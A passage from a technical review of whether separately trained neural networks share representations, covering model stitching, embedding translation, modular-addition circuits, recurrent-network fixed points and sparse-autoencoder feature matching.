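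### Stitching layers together

Researchers can stitch two networks together instead of averaging their weights. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced this technique in 2015. One network (the sender) processes an input up to some layer, a small connecting layer transforms the activations, and the remaining layers of the other network (the receiver) produce an answer. Researchers train only the connecting layer. If the combination is about as accurate as the receiver, they call the two networks compatible at the layer where they were joined.

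For image classifiers, the connecting layer is usually a 1 × 1 convolution. At each position in the image, it computes weighted sums of A's channels, using the same weights everywhere. It can therefore rotate, stretch or mix the channels but can't move information between positions.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak stitched together networks of the same architecture. Accuracy fell only a little when the networks were trained from different seeds, or when one was trained with labels and the other without. The researchers described this as support for an "Anna Karenina" view, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

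Even taken at face value, these results don't settle whether the networks share axes. The connecting layer can apply almost any linear map between channels, so stitching would succeed whether the channels were reordered, rotated or stretched. Stitching can also succeed between layers at very different depths. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez et al., 2022) compared layers of different shapes and sizes, and reported high accuracy even when late layers of one small ResNet were connected to much earlier layers of another.

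### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can also succeed between networks that rely on entirely different information. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST digits and trained some networks to recognize the colour and others the digit. When each digit had its own background colour, they could stitch a colour network into a digit network at every layer they tried, with no loss of accuracy.

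The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour with no digits and stitched it into one trained on greyscale digits. The receiver on its own scored 99 percent on digits. The stitched network classified the colour patches with 100 percent accuracy at every layer. They also replaced the sender with random noise clustered around ten arbitrary points, one for each class, and were able to stitch this into a digit network too.

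Linear algebra explains why. Suppose the sender's activations for each of ten classes cluster closely around their average, and none of the ten averages is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any ten targets we choose, some matrix maps the averages to them. The targets can be the averages that the receiver's later layers normally receive, so the connecting layer only has to learn which target each cluster maps to. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and trained the connecting layer to turn each digit into the next, so that a 7 was classified as an 8. This worked especially well in the later layers.

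Results for larger networks were more mixed. The next table shows the percentage of inputs classified correctly when the stitch came before the stated part of a ResNet-50. The last column shows the accuracy that Smith and colleagues required for compatibility. Stylized ImageNet, which appears in the table, replaces the local textures of photographs, which forces a network to rely on shape.

| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Required |
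|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

The birdsong network had learned to identify ten bird species from pictures of their songs, and the stitched network used it to sort photographs into ten classes. This worked at the last connection point, but accuracy was close to chance at the first. In general, stitches between very different networks failed in the early layers and succeeded in later ones, where a good sending network has already separated the classes.

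Successful stitching near the output is therefore weak evidence that two networks represent the same thing. In early layers, success between networks trained from different seeds should be stronger evidence, at least on natural images, because the classes are not yet in separate clusters that a linear map could relabel. Failures are harder to interpret because Smith and colleagues trained each connecting layer for only 20 epochs without tuning, so some of the pairs that failed might have been compatible.

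### Stricter stitches

The simplest remedy is to fit the connecting layer by direct matching instead of training it on the task. Researchers show both networks the same inputs, fit the map that brings A's activations as close as possible to B's, and then test whether B's later layers can use the result. Such a map couldn't turn sevens into eights, because it has to reproduce B's response to each image. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) favours direct matching because a connecting layer trained on the task can produce activations unlike any that B normally receives.

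Direct matching can also be too strict because it counts every difference between activations, including those that have no effect on B's later layers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the stitched network must imitate B's activations at every stage from the connection to the layer before the output. The paper attributes the failures that Smith and colleagues found to ordinary stitching not testing for invariances, which are changes to an input that leave a network's output unchanged. For example, changing the digit does not change a colour network's answer, but it does change a digit network's.

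*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also links stitching to the rotation-invariant scores in theory. It argues that the agreement between two networks' inner products limits the error after stitching, so networks with very similar geometry should stitch well. But networks that stitch well don't necessarily have similar geometry, as the random clusters show.

### Translating embeddings and moving directions

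Stitching needs labels, and direct matching needs both networks' responses to the same inputs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues present vec2vec, a method that needs neither. It works with text embedding models, which turn a passage into one list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The method takes a collection of embeddings from each of two models, with no information about which embeddings belong to the same text.

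The method learns maps into and out of a shared space under three main requirements. A separate network trained to detect translated embeddings must fail to distinguish them from the target model's own. Translating an embedding to the other model's space and back must return the original. Passages whose embeddings were close together before translation must also stay close afterwards. For the best pairs of models, the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) between a translated embedding and the correct one reached 0.92. In some tests, the method also matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without an error.

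The objection about relabelled clusters is weaker here, because the method has to match the clusters using only the shapes of the two collections. If both were perfectly round clouds, every rotation would fit equally well and translation would be impossible. Success therefore requires a good deal of shared structure. But it doesn't show that the two spaces are rotated copies of each other, because vec2vec uses nonlinear maps, which can correct differences in distance that no rotation could.

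Researchers have also moved individual directions between language models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, and a steering direction changes the model's behaviour when added to them. Suppose a fitted matrix B maps the first model's activations x to the second's, y = xB. A steering direction v then becomes vB. A linear probe computes xw for some column of weights w, and since x = yB⁻¹, the second model needs the weights B⁻¹w. If B is a rotation, the two rules are the same, because B⁻¹ = Bᵀ. If B also stretches some directions, a probe and a steering direction that were identical in the first model will generally differ in the second.

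In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Alan Chen, Jack Merullo and colleagues fitted linear maps between the residual streams of language models of different sizes. Probes and steering directions transferred through these maps recovered much of the performance of ones made for the target model. Features related to meaning transferred noticeably differently from features related to the structure of the text. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues transferred directions that made models refuse harmful requests or ignore a planted trigger phrase, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

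These results are useful in practice, but each tests only a small part of the residual stream, which can have thousands of dimensions. A transferred steering direction tests just one dimension, so the map could work for refusal and still fail for almost everything else.

### Sharing a basis from the start

All these methods look for a relation between bases after training, but it is much easier to give networks a common basis beforehand. Researchers can do this by training one network for a while, copying it, and continuing to train the copies on differently ordered data, which *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) calls the spawning method. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that the finished copies have no barrier between them, even without reordering neurons, if they separate late enough. For standard image classifiers, that point is still early in training. The basis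 therefore seems to settle while the network still has much to learn.

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share even more of their training, and engineers routinely average their weights. But a shared starting point doesn't guarantee a low barrier. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found high barriers between some fine-tuned copies of BERT. The copies fell into groups that corresponded to the bag-of-words and syntax-based strategies described earlier, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between groups. Since all the copies began with the same pretrained weights, the barriers probably reflect different functions more than different bases.

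Sharing just part of a network can also help, as in the experiment where freezing two copied early blocks markedly raised the matched correlation. Brown and colleagues also tested those networks with identity stitching, which connects the two networks' layers without a trained layer in between. This can work only if each of the sender's neurons provides the kind of input that the receiver already takes from its own corresponding neuron. Freezing the early blocks also lowered the error of the stitched networks.

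Residual connections may carry the early blocks' axes forward. An ordinary ResNet-20 applies a ReLU to the running total after each block, which could interfere with this. Brown and colleagues got largely the same results after removing that ReLU, so the effect doesn't depend on a fully linear stream. Both versions had residual connections, so the comparison doesn't test whether those are necessary. Widening the ResNet-20 made identity stitching work better but hardly changed how well the neurons matched. As with averaged weights, some of the success comes from wide networks' ability to work despite mismatch.

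## Do networks trained on the same task find the same algorithm?

Researchers can use similarity scores and merging experiments to compare networks without knowing how either one works. For a few small tasks, they have worked out almost every step of the computation, so they can compare the networks' algorithms directly. The best-studied is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

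### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on 30 percent of all pairs with p = 113. The networks first memorized the training pairs, and only after about 10,000 passes through the data did they learn to add the remaining pairs. (Such delayed generalization is known as grokking.) They then took one trained network apart and found the following method:

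1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency. The point's coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Combine the coordinates of a and b to get the point at the angle w(a + b), using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. These scores are the logits, which the network finally converts into probabilities.
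4. Do this for several frequencies at once and add up the logits.

If p = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart. To add 3 and 4, the network starts with the points at 216 and 288 degrees, which are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. The point (−0.81, 0.59) lies at 144 degrees, which is the position of 2, the remainder when 3 + 4 is divided by 5. With k = 2, neighbouring numbers are 144 degrees apart, but the method is the same. The table shows the logits for this sum.

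| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Both added | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone is enough to find the answer, but using both widens the gap between the right answer and the next best from 0.69 to 2.5.

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one at each frequency, explained 95 percent of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with that sum slightly improved its predictions. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others did no harm. Most of its hidden neurons each used a single frequency, so its neuron axes were closely related to the algorithm.

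### The same method with different frequencies

With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and different training runs end up with different ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) lists the frequencies of four runs on this task: {16, 30, 56}, {43, 49, 52, 53}, {19, 25, 33, 56} and {11, 12, 18}. Only one of the six pairs of runs has a frequency in common.

The frequencies can vary so freely because of a symmetry in the task. If we multiply every number by the same m, a correct sum stays correct, because m(a + b) = ma + mb. When p is prime, this relabelling can turn any frequency into any other. So if the starting weights and the training pairs are random, every frequency is equally likely to be learned. Two networks that each picked five of the 56 frequencies at random would have none in common about 61 percent of the time.

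What would a rotation-invariant score make of two such networks? Suppose we run both on every pair (a, b) and compare the layers that hold the sum, s = a + b. The first network's matrix X has the columns cos(2πks/p) and sin(2πks/p) for each of its frequencies k. The second network's matrix Y has the same columns for its own frequencies l, and no l equals any k. The numerator of linear CKA adds up the squared entries of YᵀX, and a typical entry is

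Σ cos(2πls/p) cos(2πks/p) = ½ Σ [cos(2π(k − l)s/p) + cos(2π(k + l)s/p)]

Because k and l are different numbers between 1 and (p − 1)/2, neither k − l nor k + l is a multiple of p. As s runs through its p values, which all occur equally often, each cosine on the right therefore takes evenly spaced steps around the circle, and the steps cancel out. The entries that involve sines vanish in the same way. Every entry of YᵀX is zero, so CKA is exactly 0. (Each column already has a mean of zero, so centering changes nothing.)

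For p = 5, the cosine columns for frequencies 1 and 2 are (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) and (1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81). Multiplying them entry by entry gives 1 and four values of −0.25, which add up to zero.

Real neurons compute weighted sums of these columns, but the result is the same because if two networks' columns are uncorrelated, so are weighted sums of them. A ReLU can change the result a little because it adds multiples of each neuron's frequency, and one of those may match a frequency in the other network. If the networks use m₁ and m₂ frequencies with equal strength and share q of them, CKA before the ReLU is q/√(m₁m₂). For the two runs that both used frequency 56, CKA would be 1/√12, or about 0.29.

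CCA and linear regression also give 0, no rotation brings the layers closer, and no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other. Even the logits of the two networks have a CKA of 0, because they are weighted sums of the same cosines and sines. Two networks could therefore use the same method and answer every question correctly, yet score 0 at all of these stages. The scores would rise only when the logits become probabilities, with nearly all the weight on the right answer.

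The geometries of these networks differ by more than a change of basis. With p = 5, the number 0 lies next to 1 and 4 on the first circle but next to 2 and 3 on the second, and a rotation cannot change which points are neighbours. A linear connecting layer couldn't stitch one network's circle to the other's final step either, because a linear map can squash or flip a circle but can't reorder the points around it. The two networks are instead related by a relabelling of the inputs, with the second putting each number a where the first puts 2a.

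### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also differ in how they combine the two points. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, both trained with p = 59. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The standard transformer seemed to add the angles, as in the method above, called the clock algorithm. The other seemed to average the two points.

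Averaging works because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum modulo p lie on one line through the centre of the circle. With p = 5 and k = 1, for example, the pairs (3, 4) and (0, 2) both add up to 2 modulo 5, and their midpoints lie in opposite directions, at 252 and 72 degrees. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. To treat opposite directions alike, it needs absolute values, and two ReLUs can produce one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

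The pizza algorithm has a weakness. If two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and the direction is lost. This shows up in the logits, which for one frequency are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks toward zero as a and b approach opposite positions. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 percent. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4 percent and the clock network reached 100 percent.

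"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures to tell the algorithms apart automatically. The first is how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to all pairs, which was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The second is how closely the effect on the logits of a small change to a's embedding matches the effect of the same change to b's. The agreement was 99 percent for the pizza network and 33 percent for the clock network. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it sharply from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not use circles.

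A rotation-invariant score such as CKA would not separate these algorithms correctly. Suppose a clock network and a pizza network use the same single frequency, and we compare the points from which they read off their answers. These points differ only by the factor r = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and their CKA is the square of r's average divided by the average of r². For large p, that is (2/π)² / ½ = 0.81. By CKA, two different algorithms with the same frequency would therefore look very similar, and two clocks with different frequencies would look completely unrelated.

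### Combining rearrangements

Modular addition is one of many group operations in mathematics. Another combines two rearrangements of five objects, done one after the other, into a single rearrangement with the same effect. A network can learn to predict the result for any two of the 120 possible rearrangements.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn a generalization of the clock algorithm for such tasks. It replaces each element of the group with a matrix, chosen so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle wa. The algorithm multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c, and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix.

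Every group has a fixed list of basic matrix families, called irreducible representations (unrelated to a layer's representation). For modular addition, they correspond to the frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used the same method but with different families. They call this "weak universality". Under strong universality, every run would learn the same features and circuits.

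Training favoured some families over others in the group of rearrangements of five objects. Over 50 seeds, the networks most often learned one particular four-dimensional family and a one-dimensional family, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. They never learned the six-dimensional family. The symmetry argument allows this preference, because no relabelling of the rearrangements turns one of these families into another. Two such networks would usually share at least one family, and their embeddings would then have a CKA above zero.

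Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture but disagreed about the method the networks had learned. They trained 128 networks on rearrangements of five objects and 100 on rearrangements of six, and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional family, where the matrices are single numbers. The neurons seemed to test whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a certain set, called a coset, such as all the rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5.

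One of these neurons tests whether two rearrangements, applied in order, move object 1 to place 5. They do so exactly when the first moves object 1 to the same place from which the second moves an object to place 5. The neuron receives a number for the first of these places, such as −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the negative of the number for the second, so the two cancel if the places match. Enough tests of this kind identify the answer.

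A ReLU neuron detects zero imperfectly because it also outputs zero for every negative sum. If Stander and colleagues were right that the neurons detect when their two inputs cancel, an absolute value would work better. They replaced the ReLUs in the trained networks with absolute values, without retraining, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one of the two inputs to every neuron, which should prevent them from cancelling, reduced accuracy to zero. Reversing both signs left accuracy at 100 percent.

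These interventions are strong evidence for the coset account, and the matrix account doesn't predict the improvement. Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets produces logits that correlate with those the matrix method predicts, so the good fit Chughtai and colleagues had found for the logits doesn't show which account is right. But Chughtai and colleagues had also recovered the four-dimensional matrices almost exactly from the hidden activations, and Stander and colleagues couldn't find them. The dispute is about which method the networks share, and neither account implies that every run builds the same circuits.

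### Attempts to unify the methods

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and cosets are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets you find a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the two cosets have only one number in that range in common.

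A prime p has no factors besides 1 and itself, so the networks use approximate cosets, which are stretches of neighbouring points on one of the circles. A first-layer neuron is active only if the answer lies in its stretch, and the stretches from several circles together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that random frequencies are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others if the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of p. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies grew at roughly that rate. When the modulus was 66 instead of a prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. This also fits the symmetry argument, because relabelling can't turn every frequency into every other when the modulus isn't prime.

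They also found a case in which the seed hardly matters. A network with one hidden layer uses all the frequencies if it receives the numbers directly, without a learned embedding. Two such networks share every frequency, so the argument for a CKA of 0 doesn't apply to them. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the frequencies to a handful.

Their strategy is deliberately abstract, and they compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways. The strategy doesn't specify how a network combines its two inputs, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms were supposed to differ. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

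Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that clock and pizza networks have essentially the same first hidden layer. They start from the observation that, before the ReLU, a first-layer neuron is approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are fixed angles. If the two angles are equal, this becomes

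(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

All the neurons with that frequency are then weighted sums of the same two quantities, twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the angles are unrelated, the neurons instead combine four quantities, the separate coordinates of a and b.

In hundreds of trained networks, both kinds of transformer mostly had nearly equal angles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In each, two dimensions explained over 99 percent of the variance among neurons with the same frequency. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. The evidence is good for the first layer, but Zhong and colleagues' two networks had very different logits and gradients, so a common first layer doesn't make them the same all the way to the output. Networks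 that receive the two embeddings side by side, without adding or mixing them first, learned the four-dimensional version.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count two networks as having "the same geometry" if their points form the same overall shape. This is a looser standard than CKA, which compares the distances between particular inputs. Two pizza networks with different frequencies both arrange their points in a disc, but they put different pairs of numbers in each part of it, so their CKA is 0.

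The circles also appear in a network that learned from pictures instead of symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned modular addition and used periodic features and trigonometric identities.

### Networks with memory

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time, updating a list of activations called its state. Researchers can describe its algorithm in terms of its fixed points, the states that an update leaves unchanged. If a fixed point is stable, nearby states move toward it, so the network can use it as a memory.

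Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight decay, with 30 seeds for each. They used SVCCA to compare the networks' geometry, and CKA as a check.

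In one task, the network had to remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. A typical network stored the eight possible combinations as stable fixed points at the corners of a rough cube. Unstable fixed points between these steered the state from one memory to another when a new signal arrived. To compare networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network near each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where the state ended up. The resulting map of routes was very similar across architectures and activation functions, but the geometry differed systematically with both.

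The second task was to produce a wave of a requested frequency. For each requested frequency, the networks had a single fixed point, and their state circled around it. Again, only the geometry clearly depended on the architecture. The third task was to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. The networks stored the running total along a line of approximate fixed points, but the arrangement of these points did vary with the activation function. Simple networks used one direction to add up the signal, while more complex architectures used many.

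Some of the agreement follows from the tasks. A network can't hold eight memories reliably without at least eight places where its state can settle, so the eight stable points are not surprising. The unstable points and the routes between them are better evidence of a common method. The comparison also left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up fewer than 10 percent of the networks trained on the memory task.

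Having matching fixed points is a much looser standard than having matching geometry. Any continuous, reversible change of coordinates, even one that bends the space, maps fixed points to fixed points and keeps stable ones stable. Two networks can therefore have the same arrangement of fixed points even when no rotation or other linear map aligns their states. Maheswaranathan and colleagues mainly compared different architectures, so we can't tell from their results how much the geometry varies between seeds of one architecture.

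They also found that in the third task, SVCCA similarity could be higher between a trained and an untrained network than between two trained networks with different activation functions. The score depended more on the activation function than on whether the network had learned the task.

### From small tasks to large models

Small networks trained on modular addition can use the same method without having similar representations, so a low similarity score between two large models is not enough to show that they work differently.

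It is less clear how often large models behave like this. The free choice of frequency depends on an exact symmetry of the task, and most natural tasks have nothing like it. For instance, swapping cats and trucks in a collection of photographs changes the task, because the pictures look different. Image classifiers trained from different seeds also tend to have high CKA scores, which would be impossible if their layers consisted mainly of unrelated choices like these.

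But a large language model performs many small tasks at once, and some could be solvable in more than one way. Two models might use different frequencies for the same arithmetic while their layers agreed on almost everything else. If arithmetic accounted for a small part of the variance, this difference would barely affect a similarity score for the whole layer. Chughtai and colleagues did not test larger models, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues limit their conclusions to modular addition.

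Identifying the method would also be much harder. Stander and colleagues could run their networks on every possible input and use a well-developed mathematical theory of the task, yet they reached a different conclusion from an earlier team that studied the same architecture. They recommend treating any proposed mechanism as a hypothesis until researchers have tested it by changing the network.

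## Do learned features match where neurons do not?

Two networks with few matching neurons may still represent the same properties, usually called features, along directions that each combine several neurons. Researchers have therefore tried to find these directions and compare them instead of individual neurons.

### More features than neurons

A layer with m neurons has only m perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features rarely occur together.

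Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features: cat, dog and car. In the first network, a cat adds (1, 0) to the activations, a dog adds (0, 1) and a car adds (0.71, 0.71). In the second network, the dog and car directions are swapped. If each image shows only one of the three, you can tell which one from the direction of the activations, so both networks represent the same features. Yet the first neuron responds to cats and cars in the first network, and to cats and dogs in the second. The geometry also differs, because the direction halfway between the other two is the car's in the first network and the dog's in the second. No invertible linear map can turn the first layer's activations into the second's, because it would preserve the relation car = 0.71 × (cat + dog), which holds only in the first network.

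So two networks can share all their features without sharing either their axes or their geometry. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how far this can lower the usual scores. They assumed that the n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. CKA then compares two tables, one per network, that list the inner products between the directions of every pair of features. If all directions have length 1, the n diagonal entries equal 1 in both tables. If each network's directions are random, the other entries have an average square of about 1/m and don't agree between the networks. The score is therefore roughly

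CKA ≈ n / (n + n²/m) = m / (m + n)

For 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, the score is only 0.09, even though the two networks have identical features. A pair of networks that shares only some features can score higher than a pair that shares all of them, if the second pair packs its features more tightly.

Networks trained from different seeds often have much higher CKA scores than this, so they can't be packing equally strong features at random. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that networks with similar inductive biases may arrange their features in related ways, a case their calculation doesn't cover.

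Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found that small trained networks arranged the same features differently. They trained pairs of networks from different seeds to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstruct them. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features. But at every size, the two networks spread their shared features over their neurons differently, and almost no neuron had a partner in the other network whose mixture of features correlated above 0.5 with its own. Even modest mixing lowers the correlation considerably, since a neuron that carries one feature correlates at only 1/√3, or 0.58, with a neuron that mixes that feature equally with two others.

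### Recovering the features

Packing n features into fewer neurons does not necessarily destroy information. According to compressed sensing theory, one can recover the features exactly if only k of them are active at once, their directions are spread out enough, and the number of neurons is at least on the order of k ln(n/k). For 10 active features out of 10,000, k ln(n/k) is about 69.

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, or dictionary. For an activation vector h, it computes

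z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z contains one number for each feature in the dictionary and is usually several times longer than h. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, for example, it keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and training adjusts all the weights to bring ĥ as close as possible to h.

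Longon and colleagues trained SAEs on their small networks and matched the SAE features instead of the neurons. The soft matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, possibly because the two 8-neuron networks had learned different features. In the larger networks, the learned features also matched better than those of an untrained SAE, so the improvement doesn't come merely from more dimensions and sparser activations. Features also matched better than neurons in the deep layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different seeds. These results support the idea that networks have more in common than comparing their neurons shows.

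### Pairing features across models

Researchers can't pair the features of two networks by comparing directions, because the networks' activation spaces have different axes. They can instead run both networks on the same text and pair features that respond to the same words.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the features of several pairs of language models. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then applied SVCCA and RSA to the feature directions to test whether the paired features were arranged similarly. The data points in this comparison are features, whereas in earlier studies they were inputs.

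For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. RSA would be 1 if one set of directions were a rotation of the other, so the arrangements are related but not rotated copies. However, directions in a space with many dimensions are often nearly perpendicular, so the distances between them may hardly vary. Small errors could then lower RSA considerably.

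These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mostly to punctuation and similar tokens, pairs whose strongest responses had no word in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. This usually left 10 to 30 percent of the pairs. For two Llama models, it left 7 percent, and the SVCCA score was 0.3.

Random pairing is also a weak baseline, since pairing calendar features with any other calendar features would score higher. Lan and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs within groups of related features. For 126 calendar features in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.65 with the correct pairs and 0.07 after shuffling, so the agreement goes beyond broad topics. They also compared Pythia-70m with a copy with random weights and found very low scores.

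Another option is to train one dictionary for several networks at once. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this for three vision models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT. At each training step, they encoded one model's activations into a shared list of 6,144 features and used that list to reconstruct the activations of all three models. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in each model.

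But features that are active equally often in each model are not always active on the same images. When a feature was active in one model, it was active in all three on the same image patch only about 27 to 34 percent of the time, depending on the model. For roughly the 100 features that contribute most to the activations, the figure was 50 to 80 percent, so these features seem to be the most widely shared.

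Joint training encourages this agreement, because a feature reduces the total error more if it helps reconstruct the activations of all three models. Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model and looked for the joint features in those SAEs. Between 23 and 38 percent of the joint features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with none for random directions. The rest could be real features that the separate SAEs missed, or products of the joint training.

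Crosscoders, a related kind of joint dictionary, have the same problem. Researchers first used them to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends them to models from different families, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two language models trained separately from scratch, one of which sends each token through only some of its parts. It concludes that the standard training objective overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially.

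### Two autoencoders, one network

SAEs can learn different features even when they are trained on the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the SAEs' starting weights. The SAEs share an activation space, so their feature directions can be compared directly. They paired the features one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). Random directions in a space with so many dimensions would almost never be that close.

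SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30 percent of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other SAE pointed in a nearly perpendicular direction. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another finds.

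Other studies report rates from almost zero to almost 100 percent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a dictionary of just 15 features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained SAEs on three small language models and on copies pruned by setting some of the weights to zero. All the rates below use a cosine threshold of 0.7, but the pairing rules differ.

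| Model | Features in the dictionary | Matched between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
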